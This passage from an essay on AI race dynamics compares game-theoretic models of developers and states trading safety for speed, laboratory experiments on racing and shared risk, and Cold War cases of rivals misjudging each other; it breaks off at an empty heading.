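When the risk of catastrophe is low, both sides may prefer racing to stopping. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and an agreement to stop would make both sides worse off by their own standards. Using the first section's values, and again valuing a safe loss at 20, the race is a deadlock below a risk of about 5.7%, a prisoner's dilemma from there to about 9.1%, and a stag hunt above that. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about whether there is anything to negotiate, if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 10%.

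All these models assume that speed makes AI more dangerous, or at least no safer. Sarah Kreps disputes this in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which countries can't tell how advanced their rivals are, and she thinks a faster, more open race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage, however, argues in his own chapter that competition is already leading companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also works only if the race is open as well as fast, and racing gives countries strong reasons for secrecy.

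### Whose payoffs?

Watching AI developers race doesn't tell us which game they are playing, because rivals can end up racing in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the developers to chess champions who play fiercely without realizing that all the prizes at the event are for checkers. It also compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

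Claims about the laboratories show the same confusion. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma because their employees thought that none could risk slowing down alone. That would also be true in a stag hunt. The two games differ in what a laboratory would do if it were confident that all the others had slowed down.

Two American laboratories are more likely than two hostile states to be in a stag hunt. An executive who fears extinction will probably value a competitor's safe win at well above 0.82. If the risk is 10%, that is enough to make restraint the best reply to restraint. But an executive might put the risk from the next model at 1%, or care more about the company than this suggests, and then the game could be a prisoner's dilemma. Which game two states are in depends more on whether the winner could dominate the loser and on what each government expects the other to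 do if it wins.

Each rival acts on the payoffs it perceives, and these may differ. Suppose both put the risk from hurried systems at 10%, but the first rival values a safe win by the second at 0.5, while the second values a safe win by the first at 0.9.

| | Value of the rival's safe win: 0.5 | Value of the rival's safe win: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.735 | 0.931 |
| Races alone | 0.859 | 0.898 |
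| Both race | 0.675 | 0.855 |
| Holds back alone | 0.503 | 0.827 |

The player in the right-hand column would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. But the other player races whatever happens, so the first has to race too, and both do worse than if both had held back. One player with prisoner's dilemma payoffs is enough to rule out mutual restraint, at least if the two play only once and nobody can enforce a promise.

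For an agreement between these two to work, the more trusting player needs evidence that its rival is keeping to the deal, and the rival needs a penalty for racing, or a reward for holding back, worth more than 0.124 on its own scale. Alternatively, if the rival came to believe that hurried systems carried a 30% chance of catastrophe, it too would prefer to hold back with a partner it trusted.

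## Does greater danger make rivals slow down?

In the previous section, a higher risk of catastrophe turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But the players in that game chose only once, between two speeds. Real developers can decide how much safety to give up, watch what their rivals do and change course. Researchers have built models with some of these features, and their results differ on whether greater danger makes developers more cautious.

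### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

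A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". The developer in the worked example valued a rival's safe win at 0.5, so its enmity was 0.5.

Suppose that n teams all choose the same s, and that none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount δ (delta), its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Turning a rival's win into its own is worth e × s, so the team gains δes/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and making that win more dangerous lowers its expected payoff by δ/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(ne). If that value is above 1, the teams choose the maximum, s = 1.

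This formula shows why more teams and more enmity can make the race more dangerous. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own system unsafe. With more enmity, each gains more by winning in place of a rival. A larger μ reduces the danger because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)). If everyone knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-place team. In both cases s can't exceed 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1, the value at which dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

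| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak realizes that it can win only by cutting safety. When two leaders know they are closely matched, they realize that a small cut could decide the race. But in the first row, full information is less dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability, because a team with a large lead can see that it has room to be careful.

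Greater danger makes these teams more careful if it means a worse disaster. Enmity is the gap in value between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster, so a worse disaster lowers it. The developer in the first section valued a safe win at 100, a safe loss at 20 and a catastrophe at −1,000, so its enmity is 80/1,100, or about 0.07. With five such teams and full information, the chance of disaster is 17%, compared with 67% when enmity is 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, suggests that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if coming first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy they depend on.

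### More competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger fraction goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The developer in the first section was in the same position, with an expected value of −10 if it built and −82 if it let the rival build.

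Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting every firm's computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small industry.

According to UChicago News, the three economists also think a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to a slower, safer pace. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expects one firm's restraint to have a much smaller effect. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.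 If a common rule set one pace for all of them, it would last 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down too, but not as much.

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the contest's reward for speed so that the laboratories would race that fast. In the model, they race because each wants to arrive first and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the main scenario, removing the contest for first place first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. When the risk at full speed is 25%, it closes 69%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65% in the main scenario and 44%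 in the 25% scenario.

Gan calculates that if every laboratory published its findings at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found a very different effect of openness. Their teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't copy them, so the knowledge makes them compete harder without making them more equal. Gan acknowledges that real laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and that publishing would also inform foreign rivals.

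More competitors don't increase the danger in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses players who compete through an unsafe activity that will destroy them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the big change comes when a second competitor appears, and further competitors make the players *less* reckless. Whether more firms means more danger therefore depends on how the competition works.

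### Rivals who can watch and respond

In most of these models, each team or firm settles its speed or its safety once and for all. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment while each watches the other. Their model has four parts:

- **Capability.** Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The *capability frontier* is the capability of whichever firm is ahead.
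- **Safety.** A *safety threshold* represents how far safety research and institutions have got. It rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A firm that keeps level with it is pacing.
- **Danger.** There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and would end both firms' profits permanently. The hazard is the rate at which disasters strike.
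- **Profit.** A firm's own progress makes its profit grow at rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress makes it shrink at the smaller rate β (beta).

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, or 1. If both pace, they progress half as fast, so their profits grow at a rate of 0.5. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate, and is worth the risk only if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), which is also 0.5.

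The upper cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival who will never slow down. By pacing, the leader can keep the frontier at the safety threshold until the rival catches up. But the rival's progress still reduces the leader's profits, so the leader loses the full (1 − g)α, or 1.0, in growth by slowing down. It gains by pacing only if the hazard is above 1.0.

Fudenberg and Koh show that these two cutoffs divide races into three kinds. When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1.0, both are equilibria. Above 1.0, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not. (If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, they use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

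The next table gives one example of each kind, using a discount rate of 3, as Fudenberg and Koh do in several of their examples. Each number is the value of a firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current rate of profit, when the firms start level with each other and at the safety threshold.

| | Hazard 0.3 | Hazard 0.75 | Hazard 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
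| Firm races, rival keeps pacing | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.370 |
| Both race | 0.435 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| Firm paces, rival keeps racing | 0.303 | 0.267 | 0.238 |
| **If each firm chooses once** | **Deadlock** | **Prisoner's dilemma** | **Stag hunt** |
| **If firms can watch and respond** | **Only racing** | **Racing or pacing** | **Only pacing** |

In the middle column, each firm would be in a prisoner's dilemma if it had to choose once, because racing while its rival paced would raise its payoff from 0.400 to 0.444. But a rival that sees the firm speed up will race too, which lowers the first firm's payoff to 0.364. Two firms in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore pace together without a treaty or a regulator, as long as each sees at once when the other speeds up.

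Rivals can also get stuck racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396. If the leader races from the start, its payoff is 0.3448. It would gain by slowing down only if it expected the rival to slow down too once they were level.

Greater danger makes rivals slow down in this model, but the danger may have to be very high. A hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, and a hazard of 1.0 means a 63% chance. These percentages depend on the chosen growth rates, which are not estimates for any real company.

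### Why low danger is the hard case

In this model, rivals find it harder to cooperate when the danger is modest than when it is great. A firm that starts level with its rival and races will be at the frontier whatever the rival does, so it can guarantee itself at least the payoff from both racing. At a hazard of 0.3, that payoff is 0.435, which is more than the 0.400 it would get from pacing. The rival can't deter the firm from breaking a deal, because the usual punishment is a race, which the firm prefers to pacing.

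Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms also care little enough about the distant future, racing forever is the only possible outcome, even when firms can base their decisions on everything that has happened so far. But a hazard of 0.3 is low only compared with the profits. If two firms race forever at that hazard, a disaster is certain eventually, and it happens after 3.3 units of time on average. The firms accept this because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the losses to everyone else.

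Self-restraint is therefore unreliable when danger is low. Developers who think the next model carries a small risk may be right that slowing down isn't in their interest, even though the people they endanger would still want them to. A law that made racing less profitable could change this, and so could faster safety research. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a firm gives up less growth by pacing, and the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 0.3, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium at 0.5.

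A race is harder to stop once the frontier is above the safety threshold, because the existing systems are still unsafe and the danger continues during a pause. With the values in the table and a hazard of 0.75, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about a twelfth of the time they would need to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 1.2, they will wait about twice as long, so greater danger makes them more willing to pause here too, but not by much.

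### Delay and doubt

All this assumes that each firm sees immediately what the other is doing and knows that the other is rational. Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had relaxed both assumptions in a different model, in which a firm that stops can't start again. The danger in that model comes from advancing the technology rather than using it, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

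With perfect information, firms stop once the danger is great enough. A firm left racing alone would by then prefer to stop, because a bigger lead is no longer worth the risk. Its rival knows this, so the rival can stop first and expect the firm to follow immediately.

Now suppose each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps racing, and it is still exposed to the danger the rival creates. If the delay is long enough, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing until the news arrives does better to race too. The rival reasons the same way, so both can race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if it had expected the other to.

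In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average before it ends in disaster. Stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, and racing forever is worth only about 1.2. For racing to be self-fulfilling, news of a stop would have to take more than 15 units of time on average to arrive, 15 times the average length of the race. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit falls to about 7 units, so greater danger lets rivals tolerate slower news. Slow news alone seems a weak explanation for a race that both sides understand is this dangerous.

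When news travels faster than that, each firm still prefers to stop second, so both may hold out for a while, hoping the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that this contest is short if news arrives quickly, because the firm that holds out gains only the extra progress it makes before the news reaches it.

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever happens. A rational firm's trust is the probability it gives to its rival being rational. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones:

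- **Low trust:** both firms race until disaster strikes, in every equilibrium.
- **Medium trust:** rational firms may stop together at once, but they may also race forever.
- **High trust:** a rational firm would gain by stopping first if it expected its rival to race until it heard the news. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this shrinks as trust grows.

Better transparency changes the boundaries between these zones, and not always for the better. Rational firms can agree on a date to stop, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped helps the firm that goes first, because the other will respond sooner. But it also makes an agreed date harder to keep, because each firm is tempted to continue past the date until it has proof that the other has stopped, and it loses very little by waiting if that proof comes quickly.

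Take the example with a hazard of 1, and a firm that thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational:

| Average delay in the news | Low trust is below... | High trust is above... | With 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping or racing |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Only racing |
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | Only racing |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% | Stopping first can pay |

Cutting the delay from 4 to 2 makes it impossible for these firms to stop together, and only a further cut to 0.5 makes it worthwhile to go first. Even then, two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to about 90%. If their trust rose to 15%, that maximum would be 24%.

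Stopping takes surprisingly little trust in this example. A firm that is more than 90% sure its rival is crazy may still stop, because the danger is so great that racing is nearly worthless. Rivals who see less danger need to trust each other much more. If the hazard is 0.6 and the average delay is 4, the low-trust zone extends up to 34%, and high trust begins only at 63%.

Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a case in which greater danger makes the race longer. If the danger persists after everyone has stopped, a firm that stops still bears the risk it has already created and avoids only the additional risk from going further. It should stop when the proportional gain in profit from another step is no more than the ratio of the *increase* in the hazard to the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. Suppose another step would raise profits by 20% and the hazard by 0.05, and the discount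 rate is 0.1. If the current hazard is 0.05, this ratio is 0.05/0.15, or 33%, so the firm should stop. If the current hazard is 0.4, the ratio is 0.05/0.5, or 10%, so the firm should go on, because it already expects to lose everything before long and has little future profit to protect.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan concludes, much more bleakly, that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the race. Let V be the value of a safe system, π the probability that the system is safe, D each player's loss in a catastrophe and I the cost of deploying. The player that deploys second gets a share S of the value.

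| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Deploying first | (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I |
| Coming second | SπV − (1 − π)D |

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both rows, so it cancels when a player deciding whether to go first subtracts the second row from the first. The difference is (1 − 2S)πV − I, so the player deploys once V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

A player with no rival does count D, so its threshold is higher. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the earlier example, with a deployment cost of 10, a 10% risk and a loss of 1,000, the range ran from 11 to 122. If the loss is 10,000, it runs from 11 to 1,122. A worse catastrophe doesn't change what the racers do, but it widens the range in which they should have stopped.

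Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. A player in Tan's race can't protect itself by waiting, because the other player will deploy.

Most of the disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh comes from this last assumption. Suppose instead that if one player waits, there is some chance that its rival also waits and nobody deploys. The table shows the lowest value of a safe system at which a player would deploy, if the second player gets nothing.

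| Chance that the rival holds off | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 11 |
| 10% | 22 | 122 |
| 50% | 67 | 567 |
| 100% | 122 | 1,122 |

The size of the catastrophe matters unless the rival is certain to deploy, as in the first row. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back, making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the threshold more than fivefold.

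In the RAND model in the previous section, too, the danger no longer affected a country's choice once its rival was racing. Tan replies that RAND's countries decide before the race begins, whereas the new model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. Tan describes the difference fairly, but a race under way can still slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are already racing can switch to pacing if each expects the other to respond.

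Tan also assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing, which makes the players deploy early whether or not D matters. If the second mover got 45% of the value, the threshold would rise from 11 to 111, and if it got half, neither player would have any reason to go first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm that falls behind still makes money and may catch up, and equal progress raises both firms' profits.

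Tan's assumptions fit two hostile states better than two American laboratories, which have less to lose by coming second. Even for states, the assumptions hold only if one side's victory is so complete that the loser's nuclear weapons no longer protect it, and Fearon doubted that this would happen.

Tan points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning about extinction. This fits the theory, but also the others. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would do the same if they thought the danger was low compared with the profits, or if each expected the other to keep going. The governments may also not have believed the experts.

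A serious accident would provide better evidence. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, an accident that convinced both firms the hazard was higher could make pacing possible, or even rule out constant racing. If a warning shot did slow the race, that would count against Tan's assumption that each side expects the other to deploy regardless.

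The two models also differ on the effects of transparency. Tan thinks monitoring would calm the early part of a race, since a leader that could see its rival was years behind would know it had time for safety work. Near the end, monitoring could do the opposite, because a player that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Better information can also hurt in Fudenberg and Koh's models, but it helps once news travels fast enough for the other side to respond before it has lost everything.

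### What the models leave out

Tan's model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's have two players. Tan argues that the catastrophe would still cancel out with more players, and Fudenberg and Koh say that their result for perfect information extends to any number of firms. Neither claim covers how extra players affect trust. A developer that is 90% sure that each of four rivals will stop is only 66% sure that all four will, if their decisions are independent. One firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster. The models of Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita and Gan have many competitors, but those competitors don't watch one another and adjust as the race goes on.

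Each player in the model is also a single decision-maker with fixed aims. A real government's army, treasury and voters may want different things, and the government may lose office before a deal has time to work. A chief executive who wants to slow down may have investors who don't, or employees who want to slow down more. These pressures could lead a rival to speed up or slow down, and they make its response harder to predict than in a model where every player knows the others' payoffs.

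Disagreement about the danger may be the most serious omission. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the hazard. Tan lets each player believe that its own system is safer, but not that the whole danger is imaginary. In reality, one developer may expect extinction while another thinks the idea is absurd. Suppose that two firms have the values used above, but one puts the hazard at 0.3 and the other at 0.75. Like the mismatched rivals in the previous section, both will race, because the first would race whatever its rival did and the second puts the hazard too low to pace alone. Polborn found similarly that when players value the prize differently, the most reckless one alone determines how much danger they can all end up accepting.

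## Do racers judge their rivals correctly?

The models in the previous section start from what each player believes about its rival. A real developer or government has to form that belief from public statements, leaks and whatever its spies can find, and may be wrong. Experiments give some idea of how people react to a rival, and there are well-documented cases from the nuclear age of governments overestimating and underestimating their rivals.

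### Playing at an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people recruited online compete in pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which took them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which took them one and a half steps and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and could end at random after any round from then on. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

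The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to how often the player had chosen Unsafe. It ranged from zero for a player who had always chosen Safe to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, for one who had always chosen Unsafe.

The next table shows expected winnings for players who make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, the average length under these rules. The last row shows how often participants actually chose Unsafe, excluding their first round.

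| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Game, if players can't vary their choice** | **Deadlock** | **Stag hunt** | **Stag hunt** |
| **Unsafe choices observed** | **64.0%** | **55.8%** | **56.4%** |

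At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about an eighth of what two safe players would get. Yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, partly because they could vary their choices. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, raising the expected payoff from about 59 to 99. This made it tempting to go slightly faster than the opponent, and the opponent could see it happen and respond.

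The 338 participants in the main analysis, who came from 172 pairs, behaved almost identically at 60% and 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that people would be more careful at 90%. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced either.

Players chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often in the 10% version than in the 60% version, but this is weak evidence that the danger affected their choices. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results, and it had a different mix of players, 69% of whom were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for participants' backgrounds and for the link between partners.

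The opponent's last move seemed to matter more. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. This finding is exploratory, because the researchers looked for it after their original predictions failed. In another of their analyses, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

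The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third, and this effect only just reached significance in one version of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern was slightly reversed. Laggards plausibly take more risks, and Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this for teams that know they are weak, but this experiment does little to confirm it.

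An AI catastrophe would also differ from the setback in the experiment, which hurt only the company that took the risk. A reckless opponent might beat you to the prize, but could never ruin your company along with its own. The experiment is therefore some evidence of how people respond to a competitor, but very little evidence of whether they would endanger everyone to win.

### When the loss is shared

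In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran an experiment on shared danger, with climate change in mind. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* recounts, they put people into groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, each person could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing it all.

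Each player's fair share of the target was €20, which left €20 to keep. If nobody paid anything, each player would have €40 and some risk of losing it, so the expected amount was €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. The players were therefore better off ignoring the target when the risk was 10%, and doing so was not a failure of cooperation. At 90%, they would all have been far better off reaching it.

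Even when the risk was 90%, only about half the groups reached the target. People did respond to the danger by contributing more when the risk was high. But *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst way to fail, because the players had given up much of their money and still faced the loss. They could see what everyone had paid in the previous round, but they still had to guess who would pay next.

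We can't conclude from the two experiments that people respond to shared danger but not to private danger, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. Milinski's players had a fixed target and no winner, so nobody could gain by coming first. An AI race combines the shared loss of one experiment with the prize of the other, and we can't tell from either experiment how people would behave when they face both.

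*Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about the future of AI, comes closer to that combination. Players act as governments and companies, deciding what to build and whom to trust. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and others, draws lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play. The lessons come from the game's three senior facilitators, whom a specialist questioned in a structured way. The facilitators saw races destabilise the simulated world. They also saw players repeatedly reach international agreements, which then came under strain.

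That suggests people will look for a deal, but the deal may not survive. The evidence is limited to what three people remember and think important from games without a comparison group. The designers also decided how dangerous AI would be in their game, and players who had signed up for an exercise about AI risk may have expected cooperation to be the right answer. The games are therefore more useful for showing how a race could unfold than for estimating how likely it is to unfold that way.

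### Two sides that each fear the other

In two experiments, *War or Peace* tested how people's view of relations between great powers affected their willingness to strike first against citizens of a rival country. Those who saw these relations as competitive were more willing to strike, apparently because they expected more aggression from the other side. Their strikes were mainly defensive, even between Chinese and Japanese participants, who had grown up with negative views of each other's countries.

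During the Cold War, the psychologist Scott Plous asked whether something similar was driving the nuclear arms race. Researchers usually modelled that race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each superpower would most like to keep its weapons while the other disarmed. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) compared this assumption with what politicians said they wanted. He surveyed US senators and a group of people standing in for Soviet political elites, and reviewed both governments' public declarations.

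Plous found that each superpower ranked mutual disarmament first but believed the other most wanted to keep its own weapons while its rival disarmed. He called this a "perceptual dilemma". Their actual preferences put them in something like a stag hunt, but each thought its opponent had the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, so arming seemed the only sensible reply.

The earlier example of two rivals with different values shows how much developers can lose by making this mistake. Suppose that hurried systems carry a 10% risk and that both developers value the other's safe win at 0.9, but each thinks the other values a rival's safe win at only 0.5. Each will expect the other to race whatever happens, so both will race and get 0.855 each, instead of the 0.931 they would have got if both had held back. Neither will discover its mistake, because each will see the other race, as it predicted.

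There are reasons to doubt that the superpowers were in this position. A politician who tells a researcher that he would prefer mutual disarmament may be giving the respectable answer, and public declarations are even less reliable. The Soviet half of the evidence came from stand-ins. When another researcher asked Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace activists the same question, they more often thought the superpowers were in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. We can't learn from their answers what Washington and Moscow wanted, but they show how readily onlookers assume the worst of both sides.

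Plous's idea still applies if the governments aren't both peaceful, as long as one misjudges what its rival wants. Historians have found some large misjudgments of this kind.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, grew out of a reasonable fear of a German one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, Germany had gained control of uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs.

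In 1942, however, German officials decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept only a modest research programme. The United States didn't learn for more than two years that its rival had largely dropped out of the race. It found out in November 1944, when Alsos, a mission it had sent to investigate German science, captured revealing papers in Strasbourg.

The discovery that Germany had no serious bomb programme hardly affected the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned of it. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place about ten weeks later.

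The project had acquired other purposes by then, and ending the war with Japan was arguably a good one. But it had begun as an answer to Germany, and nobody stopped to decide again whether to build the bomb once that reason was gone. A developer that starts racing because of a rival may likewise have other reasons to continue, such as investors, employees and half-built data centres, by the time it learns that the rival was never a threat.

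The Germans misjudged their opponents too. In August 1945, British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard the news of Hiroshima. Several at first refused to believe it because they had assumed they were ahead of the Americans.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In the late 1950s, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number may have been as low as four, and the gap was in America's favour.

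Both sides had helped create the mistake. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, produced some of the highest estimates. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to look stronger than he was and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A rival's claims to be racing are therefore poor evidence that it is actually racing.

The United States deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles anyway. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also thought that the American build-up had driven the Soviets to expand their own forces, so the mistaken belief in a missile gap had helped to cause an arms race.

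Others doubt that the Soviets were simply reacting. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, points to periods when the United States did nothing and the Soviet Union went ahead anyway. The later history of land-based intercontinental missiles gives this view some support. The United States stopped adding to its force in 1967, at just over 1,000 missiles, while the Soviet Union kept going until it had about 1,600. Defenders of McNamara can answer that the Soviets were catching up after years of inferiority, and that America was meanwhile fitting several warheads to each missile. Either way, a country that learns its rival is behind can't assume the rival will accept staying behind.

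### The Soviet germ weapons

In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. Three years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be doing civilian research.

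In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but they didn't learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992. The Soviet Union had signed a major treaty banning such weapons and cheated on it for almost the treaty's entire existence.

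Even here, some of the cheats had misjudged their rival. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, wrote that he had believed the Americans were also running a secret weapons programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited the old American sites and found none.

Being deceived did the Americans relatively little harm. They had given up biological weapons partly because they thought such weapons were of limited military use to a country that already had nuclear ones. A developer that wrongly trusted a rival not to build superintelligence might not have a chance to learn from the mistake.

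A similar complaint arose over the first talks on limiting nuclear missiles. According to a statement in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing from the early 1970s, American negotiators had assumed that the Soviets shared their overriding goal of a stable balance, when the Soviets wanted an advantage. People can misjudge a rival by assuming it shares their good intentions, as well as by imagining bad ones.

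### Which mistake is worse?

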